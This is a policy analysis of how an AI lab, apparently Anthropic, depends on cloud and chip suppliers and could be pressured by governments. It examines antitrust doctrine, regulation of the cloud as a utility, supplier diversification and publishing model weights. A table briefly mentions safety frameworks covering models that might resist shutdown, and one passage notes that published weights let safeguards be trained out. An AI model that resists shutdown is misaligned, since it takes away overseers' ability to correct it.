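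In practice Amazon could work with the Pentagon and keep backing Anthropic. In May 2026 the Pentagon signed AI contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia while all four were still backing Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026).

Amazon has since gained more reason to keep Anthropic. *Anthropic IPO Preview* cites a $50.5 billion rise in the value of Amazon's preferred stock in the second quarter, and by the end of September the whole holding was worth $238.7 billion. Using that figure in the first row raises the break-even point to about $46 billion a year, more than twice the federal cloud market in 2025. But a stock-market listing makes it easier for a large investor to sell, and each sale by Amazon would weaken the protection its stake gives Anthropic.

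SpaceX might well decide differently. It has no known stake in Anthropic on that scale and says it could easily rent the machines to others, so B and S are both small, while its government business, G, is large.

### What changed the labs' policies

If government pressure matters, labs should have changed their safety rules in response to it. State pressure is the more likely cause of a change if an official asked for it first, and competition is more likely if the lab cites its rivals and no official is known to have asked. The table applies this test to eight changes by three labs. The last column is a judgement about the main cause, and several of the changes had more than one cause.

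| Date | Lab | Change | Direction | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms | Looser | Competition and the prospect of defence work |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without similar ones | Looser | Competition |
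| September 2025 | Google | Extended its safety framework to harmful manipulation and to models that might resist shutdown | Stricter | Own judgement |
| Autumn 2025 to February 2026 | Anthropic | Agreed to give up most limits on military use, but kept two | Looser | The Pentagon as a customer |
| By February 2026 | OpenAI and Google | Accepted any lawful military use | Looser | The Pentagon as a customer |
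| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its commitment to pause development by itself if its safeguards fell behind | Looser | Competition |
| June 2026 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.6 only to approved partners at first | Stricter | A White House request |
| June and July 2026 | Anthropic | Added a stricter cybersecurity filter and gave government testers earlier access | Stricter | The Commerce Department's order |

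Anthropic's February change is the hardest to classify. On the day Hegseth met Amodei, the company published a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. The timing looks suspicious, but the Pentagon wanted freedom to use Claude and had no evident interest in when Anthropic would pause training. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

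The policy's history also suggests competitive pressure. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a critical essay, notes that Anthropic originally reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers declined to match them. In October 2024, well before the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic replaced some numerical limits with vaguer ones. SaferAI, which grades labs on risk management, then cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The essay adds that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy, but this is weak evidence of a commercial motive because the valuation rose through almost the whole period.

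*Anthropic's IPO Rush Runs on Narrative, Not Numbers* (RealClearMarkets, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the pressure to survive economically while keeping the company's values "just incredible". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will slow its development only if the whole industry does. The government's inaction still had some influence on the February change, since Anthropic gave the lack of progress on federal safety rules as one of its reasons.

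Google's decision in February 2025 came two weeks after President Trump took office, so it may have been partly meant to please the new administration. There is no public evidence that an official asked for it. Two Google executives explained it by citing global competition over AI, and argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on national security.

The Pentagon's "lawful use" demand had a clearer effect. Michigan Public's *Hegseth threatens to cancel Anthropic's $200 million contract over "woke AI" concerns* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted it. Each had a contract worth up to $200 million, the same as Anthropic's. That is about 0.05% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent, which exceeded $400 billion, so the contract alone can hardly explain Google's decision.

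It probably mattered more that the labs gave up little by agreeing. One source told Axios that the clause barely mattered for unclassified work, where staff would mostly use the tools to make slides. Agreeing to it for classified work was harder. According to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026), executives at OpenAI and Google shared some of Anthropic's concerns, and the companies may have feared a revolt by their engineers. In 2018 Google gave up Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, after a damaging fight with its staff. OpenAI faced similar pressure in March 2026, when it added wording against domestic surveillance to its new Pentagon agreement after public criticism.

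Governments appear to be the main cause of four of the eight changes, each time acting as a customer or dealing with the lab directly. No known threat to a supplier caused any of the eight. This fits the model, since the only open threat to a supplier had a weak legal basis and the largest suppliers had good reasons to resist. A threat with a sound legal basis, or one aimed at a supplier with less to lose, might have worked.

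### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that its views on AI regulation and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic tells IPO investors it could be targeted* (2026). The risks it listed included investigations, selective enforcement, worse treatment in government contracts and unfavourable visa decisions for its staff. It also told investors that it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and supporting political groups.

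Several of these risks were already real. Besides the Pentagon case and the possible return of export controls, the prospectus mentioned a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and the White House's framework for unreleased models. It also warned that Anthropic's deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. An antitrust case would pressure the lab and its suppliers at the same time, and officials could defend it on grounds unrelated to safety.

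Customers may react before officials do. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the Pentagon dispute could lead customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contract protections. Anthropic also told investors that it might suffer "material revenue losses", according to Business Standard.

These warnings are better evidence of what Anthropic could lose than of how likely the loss is. Companies have a legal incentive to disclose every serious risk before they sell shares, and The News International points out that such warnings are common, particularly among government contractors. Anthropic's are more specific than most because some of the events they describe had already happened.

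A stock market listing could make Anthropic more cautious about clashing with the government, because public shareholders can respond to a dispute by selling their shares. But as a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its directors can therefore defend a costly safety rule more easily than directors of an ordinary company could.

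### Where the model can mislead

Both disputes involved the same lab and the same administration, and took place within five months. Anthropic was also an unusual target, with fast-growing sales and two very rich backers. By October it had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz. A smaller lab with a single supplier would probably give in much sooner.

The model also treats each dispute as a single event, although each one affects the next. A lab that gives way may invite another demand, and a government can carry out its threat with less harm to itself once it has found a replacement. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". A similar threat to Anthropic would therefore be more believable today, at least as far as the military's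 own needs are concerned.

The most serious gap is anticipatory compliance, in which a lab changes its plans because it expects trouble. For example, its policy team might leave a restriction on police use out of a draft after an executive remarks that the timing is bad. No official would have asked for anything, and the published policy would show no change. Even if the lab published a looser rule, it could honestly call the decision its own. The table of eight changes therefore probably understates the effect of state pressure, by an unknown amount. Internal emails could reveal more, but they usually become public only through a lawsuit or a former employee.

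## Test whether cloud computing is an essential facility

A company can normally choose its customers. SpaceX may end its lease with Anthropic on 90 days' notice without giving a reason, and any cloud provider may decline to renew an expired contract. Competition law makes a rare exception for an essential facility, an input that rivals need and cannot duplicate, and a court may order its owner to share it. If cloud computing qualified, a lab could ask a court to order a supplier to keep serving it.

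### The American cases

The doctrine began with the railway crossings at St Louis, where some two dozen railroads met at the Mississippi. A group of them had bought the bridges and the main ferry company, so other railroads could not cross the river without the group's permission. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), the Supreme Court ruled the arrangement illegal. It let the group keep the crossings, provided that any other railroad could join on reasonable terms and that those outside the group got nearly equal treatment.

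Otter Tail Power Company served hundreds of small towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When a few towns wanted to run their own electricity systems, the company refused to sell them power wholesale or to carry other producers' power over its lines, which left them no practical way to get power. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that the company had illegally used its control of the lines to keep the towns from competing with it.

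The Supreme Court set out no general test in either case. A federal appeals court in Chicago supplied one in *MCI v. AT&T* (1983). MCI sold long-distance telephone service to businesses and needed AT&T's local networks to reach their phones. The court required a company in MCI's position to show four things:

1. A monopolist controls the facility.
2. A competitor cannot practically or reasonably duplicate it.
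3. The monopolist has denied the competitor its use.
4. The monopolist could feasibly provide it.

MCI met the test. Nobody could reasonably have built a second local telephone network, and AT&T could have connected MCI's lines without much trouble.

The Supreme Court has never adopted this test. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), which concerned a complaint that Verizon had given rivals poor access to its New York network, the justices neither accepted nor rejected the essential-facilities doctrine, but they were plainly sceptical. They said that a company has less incentive to build something if it must share it, that judges are poorly suited to setting prices and terms, and that forcing competitors to deal with each other may help them collude. They added that the doctrine serves no purpose where a regulator can already order access.

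*Trinko* left limited room for claims by customers that a monopolist drops. In 1985 the Court had upheld a verdict against a ski company in Aspen that ended a joint lift ticket with its smaller neighbour, even though the ticket seemed profitable. *Trinko* placed that case at or near the outer limit of liability. The ski company had once chosen to offer the joint ticket, whereas Verizon had never chosen to sell the access its rivals wanted. A cloud company that cut off a paying lab would look more like the ski company.

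### The European cases

The leading European case concerned newspaper delivery. Oscar Bronner published a small Austrian daily and wanted Mediaprint, a much larger rival, to deliver it to subscribers' homes for a fee. In *Bronner* (1998), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Mediaprint could refuse unless three conditions were met: the refusal was likely to eliminate all competition from Bronner, it had no objective justification, and the delivery service was indispensable. Bronner could still use the post, shops and kiosks. He would also have had to show that a second delivery network would be unprofitable even for a paper with a circulation like Mediaprint's, not just for one as small as his.

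The Court narrowed this rule in February 2025. Google had refused to make an electric-car charging app from the Italian energy group Enel work with Android Auto, which displays phone apps on a car's screen. Italy's competition authority fined Google about €102 million. The Court held that a dominant company cannot rely on *Bronner*'s indispensability condition if it developed its platform for other companies' use as well as its own. Its refusal can be illegal even if the app could survive without the platform. The company may still refuse if access would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

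The *Android Auto* judgment could help a lab, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft built their clouds to rent them to other companies. But Google could add Enel's app without removing anyone else's, whereas a chip training one lab's model cannot train another's at the same time. A court might therefore hesitate to extend the judgment from software connections to scarce chips.

Existing customers also have some protection under *United Brands* (1978), in which the Court ruled that a dominant supplier may not stop serving a long-standing customer whose orders are in no way unusual. Both rulings apply only to dominant companies, so a lab would first have to prove that its supplier is dominant.

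### A lab that loses its largest supplier

If SpaceX gave Anthropic notice and Anthropic sued under the four-part American test, the claim would probably fail at the start, because SpaceX has no monopoly over cloud computing. Even Amazon, the largest provider, has less than a third of the world market. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% of a market was enough for a monopoly and 33% certainly was not. The cloud market's concentration index of 0.14 is also below the 0.18 at which US agencies call a market highly concentrated, according to Akimitsu.

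Anthropic's lawyers would try to define the market more narrowly. A company that needs 100,000 recent chips in a single cluster within six months cannot use most of what the cloud industry sells. Perhaps only one or two companies could supply it. Akimitsu notes that a concentration figure is informative only if the market is drawn where substitution becomes hard, which supports this approach. To persuade a judge, Anthropic would need evidence such as how many offers it received, how long each supplier would take to deliver and how much prices had risen.

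Akimitsu concludes that antitrust law cannot reach the real monopolies higher up the supply chain, in chip-printing machines and chip packaging, because they are under foreign or state control. A lab would also have difficulty suing these companies, since they neither compete with it nor sell to it directly.

It is less clear whether Anthropic could duplicate the lost compute. SpaceX, Oracle and CoreWeave have built large AI data centres in recent years, which suggests that a rich company can do it. Anthropic also has other suppliers and is leasing sites of its own. But a replacement takes time. When OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its work to Microsoft's cloud, it had to adapt its software, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later, according to FTC staff.

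Documents the FTC collected show how tight supply can become. In late 2023, AI developers reported waiting months to rent chips from the major clouds. One said access was impossible without an existing contract or advance payment. A cloud company wrote in an internal document that a few large customers with steep discounts took a disproportionate share of its scarce GPUs. Another internal document described start-ups that the provider had to turn away because they needed short bursts of computing and could not commit to long deals. This evidence is old, but Anthropic still arranges its compute 12 to 18 months ahead. If delivery times grew to three years, a court might well accept that no lab could replace its main supplier before its business collapsed.

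If SpaceX cut off Anthropic, denial would be easy to prove, because SpaceX would be ending a service that it had sold at a profit to a competitor of its own AI division. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic. Denial would be harder to prove against Nscale or Lambda, because neither is known for a frontier model of its own. No supplier has yet cut off a frontier lab.

SpaceX could provide the service, since it had already been doing so. Its best defence would be that it now needed the machines itself. Musk gave this reason when he explained the short lease. The shortage that makes compute hard for the lab to replace also gives the supplier a believable reason to withdraw it. The bridges at St Louis could carry another railroad's trains, but a full data centre can take a new customer only if an existing user gives up machines.

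Anthropic would therefore lose today mainly because its supplier is not a monopolist, and perhaps also because it could get the compute elsewhere. A small lab with a single supplier would have more trouble doing so, but its claim would be little better because its supplier would not be a monopolist either. *Bronner* also suggests that a European court would not make allowances for the lab's size.

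### What the FTC study found

The FTC study came closer than any court case to examining how labs depend on the cloud. In January 2024 the agency ordered five companies to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. By the time staff published their findings a year later, Microsoft had reportedly invested $13.75 billion, Amazon $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion.

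The partnerships required the labs to spend a large part of that money on the investor's own cloud, which FTC staff called "circular spending". Some agreements also limited a lab's right to use other clouds. Microsoft, for instance, was publicly described as OpenAI's "exclusive cloud provider". Such terms weaken an essential-facilities claim, because the supplier can answer that the lab could have used other clouds if it had not agreed to the restriction.

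FTC staff listed three effects to watch. Cloud companies might restrict computing for labs that compete with their partners. Labs might find it harder to change providers, for contractual and technical reasons. And cloud companies might use what they learned about a lab's models, finances and customers to build competing products. The documents also showed that at least some of the companies had considered whether a cloud provider might eventually buy its partner lab.

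Staff did not conclude that anyone had broken the law, and they did not define a market, which a monopoly case would require. Two of the agency's commissioners objected even to the list of possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2025) advised readers to skip that part or read it "with tremendous skepticism", because the study was quick and covered only three partnerships. He became the agency's chairman three days later.

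Ferguson's objection to the predictions is fair, but it does not apply to the contracts and internal documents that staff described, which he supported publishing. He also wrote that the FTC must ensure that big technology companies do not control AI developers in order to blunt a competitive threat. In *FTC Report on the Artificial Intelligence Sector Illuminates Future Enforcement* (2025), the law firm Squire Patton Boggs read the study and the commissioners' statements together as a guide to future cases. However, an FTC case would be of little use to a lab in a dispute with the administration, because the president's appointees would decide whether to bring it.

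### The British and European investigations

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated cloud services from October 2023 to July 2025 and found that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power. Each had about 30% to 40% of the British market, as ARY News reported in *Microsoft faces second major UK investigation*. Fees for moving data out and technical incompatibilities made it harder for customers to switch or to use several clouds, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software through the UK digital markets competition*.

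The CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* recommended that the regulator consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it impose binding rules on them. The CMA has not done this for cloud services. In March 2026 it announced voluntary steps by the two companies on data fees and compatibility, and chose to investigate Microsoft's business software instead. In October it proposed strategic market status for that software, and it must make a final decision by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026).

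The cloud work continues more slowly. *Business software and cloud services* (2026) reports that in October the CMA thought further action could improve customers' choice. In November the CMA began collecting evidence on how developers use Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, and on the tools that control who can use a company's cloud account. Both can affect how easily a customer moves its work elsewhere.

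The European Union went further on 8 December 2026, when it designated Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, its law on the largest technology platforms. They are the first cloud services to be designated, and the companies have six months to comply. The European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act* explains that the two are the EU's largest cloud providers and have held a leading position for nearly two decades. It adds that their proprietary technology makes it hard for businesses to leave, and that their large investments in AI strengthen their position.

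Amazon said it would challenge the decision in court, and Microsoft criticised the Commission for ignoring Google Cloud's growing power (Foo, 2026, *Amazon and Microsoft ordered to comply with EU’s Big Tech gatekeeper rules*). A separate EU investigation is examining whether the Act's existing duties suit the cloud. It was still open on the day of the designations (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*). The Commission had aimed to finish it in about 18 months, or by roughly May 2027 (Slaughter and May, *CMA announces actions on business software and cloud services*).

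A lab could cite the British and European findings as evidence that its supplier is powerful, but they are about business customers in general. A judge might doubt that they apply to a lab that spends billions and runs its software on several kinds of chip. The Digital Markets Act also does not require a supplier to keep serving a cloud customer. Its requirement of fair and non-discriminatory access covers app stores, search engines and social networks. The cloud rules should make it easier for a lab to leave Amazon, but they would not stop Amazon from cutting off its service. The rules do not cover SpaceX or Google's cloud.

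### When a government is behind the refusal

A duty to deal would do little to protect a lab from a lawful government order. Suppose cloud companies had to serve every lab, and the Pentagon used the Defense Production Act to claim the machines that Anthropic was renting from SpaceX. A judge would be very unlikely to order SpaceX to disobey a valid federal order to meet a general duty under competition law. The Act also protects SpaceX from claims for damages if it obeys. The same would be true of sanctions or an export order addressed to the supplier, in that a judge would be very unlikely to order the supplier to disobey them.

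A supplier has less of an excuse if the order it obeyed turns out to be unlawful. Hegseth's ban on commercial activity with Anthropic had no legal effect, so a supplier that obeyed it could not have claimed that the law left it no choice. It might still have had a defence under *Phonetele v. AT&T* (1981), in which a federal appeals court accepted that a regulated company could justify its conduct by showing that it had a reasonable basis for thinking the regulator's concerns required it. A cloud company might use that argument to defend what it did in the first days after an announcement like Hegseth's, but the argument would be much less convincing once the company's lawyers had read the statutes.

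The duty could make more difference if an official only made a phone call. In the bargaining model, it would raise the supplier's cost of dropping a lab by the damages the supplier might have to pay, which American antitrust law triples. PitchBook estimates that an emergency move away from SpaceX would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, so the tripled damages would be $9 billion to $15 billion. Even if SpaceX thought Anthropic had only a one-in-ten chance of winning, it would have to weigh an expected loss of $0.9 billion to $1.5 billion against whatever it hoped to gain by pleasing the official.

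The duty would also let a nervous executive tell the official that the company's lawyers would not allow it. If the supplier gave in anyway, the lab could sue and demand the supplier's emails, which might reveal the official's call.

Existing American antitrust law would probably not provide this protection, even if a court accepted that the cloud was essential. Judges look for a refusal meant to hurt competition. In *Novell v. Microsoft* (2013), a federal appeals court required the plaintiff to show conduct that would be irrational except for its harm to a competitor. A supplier that dropped a lab to save a government contract would have a rational reason unrelated to competition. Clearer proof that an official caused the refusal would therefore weaken the lab's antitrust case.

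European law may also excuse a supplier that faces enough government pressure. In *Asia Motor France* (1996), an EU court accepted that companies might escape liability if national authorities had imposed the conduct on them through "irresistible pressures", such as a threat of measures likely to cause them substantial losses. An official might make that kind of threat to a cloud company. But the case concerned French authorities, and a European court might give less weight to pressure from the US government.

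An essential facility lawsuit can also take too long to help a lab. MCI sued AT&T in 1974 and got its appeal ruling in 1983. A lab with 90 days' notice would need a temporary injunction within weeks, and to get one it would have to show that it was likely to win.

### Regulating the cloud as a utility

A legislature could solve the problem of motive by requiring cloud companies to serve all customers fairly, whatever their reasons for wanting to refuse. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue for this kind of rule in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They draw on rules that American law has long applied to railways, telephone companies and electricity suppliers. Railways had to carry every shipper's goods on similar terms, and at times the law also stopped them from owning the businesses whose goods they carried.

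In *How to Regulate the Cloud*, written for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2025) turns the idea into draft federal legislation. He blames the market's problems on concentration, conflicts of interest, hidden prices, high switching costs and the many products cloud companies can bundle. The three largest clouds have about two-thirds of the market, close to the shares of the top three American airlines (63%) and the top three fixed broadband companies (68%).

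His proposals include imposing a neutrality rule on cloud companies and separating the cloud from conflicting businesses. He would also make it easier to move data and work between clouds, treat the cloud as critical infrastructure, restrict ownership by foreign adversaries and require providers to verify customers' identities.

A neutrality rule would do the most to protect a lab's independence. It would forbid Amazon from dropping Anthropic because an official disliked Anthropic's policy on weapons, and Anthropic would not have to prove that Amazon wanted to harm a competitor. The supplier would still need the right to refuse a customer that did not pay, broke the law or endangered its systems, so an official could suggest one of those reasons as a pretext. Amazon said it removed WikiLeaks for breaching its terms, and a neutrality rule would at least have let WikiLeaks challenge that explanation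 in court.

Separation would bar Amazon from running a competing AI business, so Amazon would have less reason to study Anthropic's confidential information or keep scarce chips for itself, and might hold less information for a government to request. But a strict version might also force Amazon to sell its stake in Anthropic, and that stake gave it a strong reason to resist the Pentagon. With the stake, Amazon would gain by dropping Anthropic only if more than $21 billion a year in federal revenue were at risk. Without it, that threshold would fall to about $10 billion, and almost to zero if Amazon could also rent the machines to someone else.

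The main objection is that the state has more control over a regulated utility. A regulator that approves a company's prices or licences gains a new way to pressure it, by withholding approval. From 1945 to 1975, Western Union and two other American telegraph companies secretly gave the government copies of international telegrams in a programme called Shamrock. They were regulated carriers with a duty to serve the public, but that duty did not protect their customers' privacy. Ramzanali's customer checks could help catch criminals and hostile states, but they would also give cloud companies more information that officials could request.

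Amazon already depends on the government for contracts and permits, so light regulation might add little to its exposure to government pressure. If only a federal agency could enforce the neutrality rule, an administration that wanted a lab cut off could ignore the lab's complaint. The rule would protect the lab better if the lab could sue the supplier itself and get a quick hearing.

California's utility regulator once required telephone companies to disconnect a customer if a law-enforcement official merely wrote that the customer was using the line illegally. The state's supreme court struck down that procedure in *Sokol v. Public Utilities Commission* (1966). It ruled that the police must first persuade an impartial tribunal that they had probable cause, and that the customer must have a prompt chance to challenge the decision. A cloud law could require the same two steps whenever an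 official wanted a provider to cut off a lab.

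## Test whether more suppliers would protect a lab

Competition law would probably not force a supplier to keep serving a lab, so a lab's main protection is to have other suppliers. This helps if one cloud company leaves for its own reasons, such as wanting its chips back, because the others can keep serving the lab. It helps less against a government, which can order all of them to stop.

Some invented odds show the difference. Suppose each supplier has a 5% chance of dropping the lab in a given year for its own reasons. A lab with one supplier then has a 5% chance of losing all its compute, while a lab with four American suppliers that decide independently has a 1 in 160,000 chance. Now add a 2% chance that the government orders every American cloud company to stop serving the lab. The chance of losing everything rises to about 2%, whether the lab has four American suppliers or forty.

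Informal pressure falls in between. If an official phones four suppliers and each has a 25% chance of giving in, there is a 0.4% chance that all four give in and a 68% chance that at least one does, assuming they decide independently. In practice they would not, since they would read the same news and ask their lawyers the same questions.

### Several clouds

Renting from several clouds protects a lab well against an outage, a price rise or a supplier's bankruptcy. The PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes told Lauricella in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller lab because it has spread its compute across so many providers. He added that if a new site is late, the lab has to limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute elsewhere.

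Having several cloud suppliers did not protect Anthropic in June 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that this was because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not on the platforms that resold its models.

A true backup is expensive. To replace supplier A's 40% at once, the invented lab's other three suppliers would need to hold spare machines equal to two-thirds of what they already provide. Few labs would pay for that many idle chips during a shortage. A cheaper reserve is the compute the lab uses for its own research. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Kahn's figures suggest about a fifth, though the two articles seem to count costs differently. A lab with this pattern of spending could lose 40% of its compute, stop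 much of its research and keep all its customers. It would fall behind its competitors but survive long enough to find another supplier.

Long contracts also make a lab more sensitive to lost sales. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that only two companies outside banking had more cash than Anthropic at the end of June. But Anthropic needs yearly revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend on compute. A government can hurt those sales directly, as one did in June, without involving any supplier.

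### The EU's rules on switching

The EU's Data Act gives customers the right to switch cloud providers. Since September 2025, customers in the EU have had to give at most two months' notice to start a switch. The old provider then normally has 30 days to complete the move, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. From 12 January 2027, providers may no longer charge for the switch, including for moving data out.

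These rules suit a company that wants to move its payroll system. They would help a frontier lab much less:

- The Act gives customers a right to leave, and a lab under pressure usually needs a right to stay.
- It does not create spare chips at the new provider.
- The old provider must take reasonable steps to help a customer get similar results elsewhere, but it does not have to develop new technology. Amazon would not have to make software written for Trainium run on a TPU.
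- Services built mostly to one customer's needs escape some of the rules, including the ban on charges. A campus like the one Amazon developed for Anthropic might qualify.
- A fixed-term contract can still include a penalty for leaving early, which could be very large for a lab that has promised to spend $100 billion.

An American lab that signs its cloud contracts in California would probably get no benefit at all, except through a European subsidiary.

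The Act offers a little protection against surveillance. Providers must take steps to stop foreign governments from obtaining non-personal data held in the EU when handing it over would break European law. That might slow an American request for a lab's usage records, but an American cloud company would then have to choose between complying with the request and obeying European law.

### Several kinds of chip

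A lab that can use only one kind of chip depends on that chip's designer, however many clouds it rents from. Anthropic can use four kinds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story, quotes the analyst Patrick Moorhead, who thinks this puts Anthropic in a completely different bargaining position from a customer that cannot switch chips. Having several options also protects the company if one designer runs short or keeps its best chips for itself.

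Having more suppliers gives a lab much less protection against a state. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are all American and rely on TSMC in Taiwan to make their advanced chips.

Changing chips is harder for training than for serving users. When a lab serves users, each group of servers runs its own copy of the model, so engineers can get one copy working on the new chip, check that its answers match and then move users across gradually. A training run ties thousands of chips together for weeks or months. To move it, engineers have to rewrite the routines that do the calculations, change how they divide the model among the chips and get the network to keep up. A small numerical error may spoil the run long after it starts.

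Labs publish little about how long this takes, but a few cases give a rough idea:

- OpenAI was apparently still moving to Microsoft's cloud 17 months after it agreed to do so, and it probably used Nvidia chips at both ends.
- DeepSeek lost months trying to train a model on Huawei's chips and then went back to Nvidia's.
- Anthropic agreed to use Trainium in September 2023, and Amazon opened its huge Trainium campus for the company in October 2025. Much of that time went on designing newer chips and constructing the site, so the software alone may have taken far less.

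A lab that starts preparing only after it receives notice will therefore probably need many months for serving and perhaps more than a year for training. A lab that has already prepared, as Anthropic has, can move much faster. Moorhead thinks only the largest labs can afford to prepare, and Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, doubts that smaller companies would find it worth the effort.

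Anthropic is also starting to design its own chips. 鲍 reports in *Anthropic自研芯片落子* that the company hired Amir Salek, who started Google's chip business in 2013 and led the first seven generations of the TPU. Anthropic has also agreed to buy about $250 million of chips from Fractile, a British start-up, and plans to design hardware with Samsung. Having its own chips would make it less dependent on other chip designers, though probably not for several years. It would still need a factory to make them, and the factories that make advanced chips use American equipment, which gives the US government a basis for controlling their exports.

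### Data centres the lab leases or owns

A lab that controls its own site no longer has to worry that a cloud company will want the machines back for its own AI products. Anthropic's leasing programme, Anthropic Direct, is a step towards that control. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five years.

Leasing replaces one supplier with several, and any of them could fail to deliver. Anthropic owns very little. Global Data Center Hub reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, a small fraction of the value of the leases it had signed. Some of its power agreements last 20 years, while its chip leases last five, so it may have to keep paying for electricity at sites where it has no current chips.

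Full ownership would cost far more up front. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at nearly $40 billion. Parekh estimates that Anthropic has about 5 GW in 2026, so owning a fifth of its capacity would cost about that much, a little under a third of the cash the company had in October. Power and cooling can take years to put in place, and the chips would soon need replacing.

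Owning its sites protects a lab from pressure on a landlord. To shut down one of those sites, an official would have to act against the lab itself, which would then know about it and could go to court. But the lab would still need permits, grid power and new chips. The government could also use the Defense Production Act to place an order directly with the lab and require it to serve the military first.

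### Capacity in other countries

The concentration index can mislead an analyst who counts only companies. The invented lab gets 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of its compute from four suppliers. If all four are American, the United States' share is 100% and the index by country is 1. If the lab replaces its 20% supplier with a foreign company whose site is abroad, the index by country falls to 0.8² + 0.2², or 0.68.

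| What the analyst counts | Shares | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 0.30 |
| Countries, with four US suppliers | 100% | 1 |
| Countries, with 20% moved abroad | 80%, 20% | 0.68 |
| Governments that control the chips, if the foreign site uses chips under US export rules | 100% | 1 |

The last row matters most in a dispute with Washington. The foreign site could keep using the chips it had, but the US government could require a licence for replacements and refuse to grant one. Huawei is the main alternative to American designs, but the Commerce Department warned in May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break US export rules.

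Classifying suppliers by their home country can easily make a lab look less dependent on one country than it is, as Anthropic's own figures show. Counting Nscale's 9% of the cloud commitments as British gives an index by country of about 0.84. But Nscale's campus for Anthropic is in West Virginia, so for most purposes that 9% should be counted as American, like the rest.

Foreign capacity does weaken pressure that relies on Pentagon contracts. A foreign cloud company with no such contracts would have had little to lose by ignoring Hegseth's ban in February. By Clayton and colleagues' formula, even a fairly small source of compute outside a state's reach is valuable, and a lab like Anthropic might be able to keep serving most of its customers with a fifth of its compute.

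An export order would have the opposite effect. To run a new model on servers in Norway, an American lab has to send the weights there. The Commerce Department's June letter required a licence for such transfers to any country. Under such an order, the foreign servers would be the first the lab could not use for the new model.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, which costs more in Europe than in the United States. The host government would also gain some control over the lab through the site's permits and electricity.

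### Publishing the weights

A lab could instead publish its model's weights, so that anyone with suitable machines could run the model. No government can recall every copy of a file that thousands of people have downloaded. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict exports of strong encryption, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software. By 2000 the government had dropped most of the controls.

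Running a finished model takes far less compute than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At four bits each, they fill 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten Nvidia H200 chips. A company would want perhaps sixteen chips to leave room for the calculations, which many companies could afford. It would want many more if it had a lot of users.

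Customers have good reason to like this arrangement. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, said buyers cannot know whether the US government will shut off future American models. "That's a big advantage to open models," he added.

Publishing a model's weights protects the model but weakens the lab's safety policy, because anyone who has the weights can train the safeguards out. If Anthropic had published Claude's weights in 2025, the Pentagon could have run Claude on its own machines and removed the restrictions it was trying to negotiate away. A licence might have forbidden this, but Anthropic would have had to enforce it against the military in court. If the model's weights had been public during the June dispute, the government could not have stopped people from using it, even if Amazon's finding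 had been as serious as officials feared. Publication cannot be undone, so it is a poor choice for a lab that might discover a danger after release.

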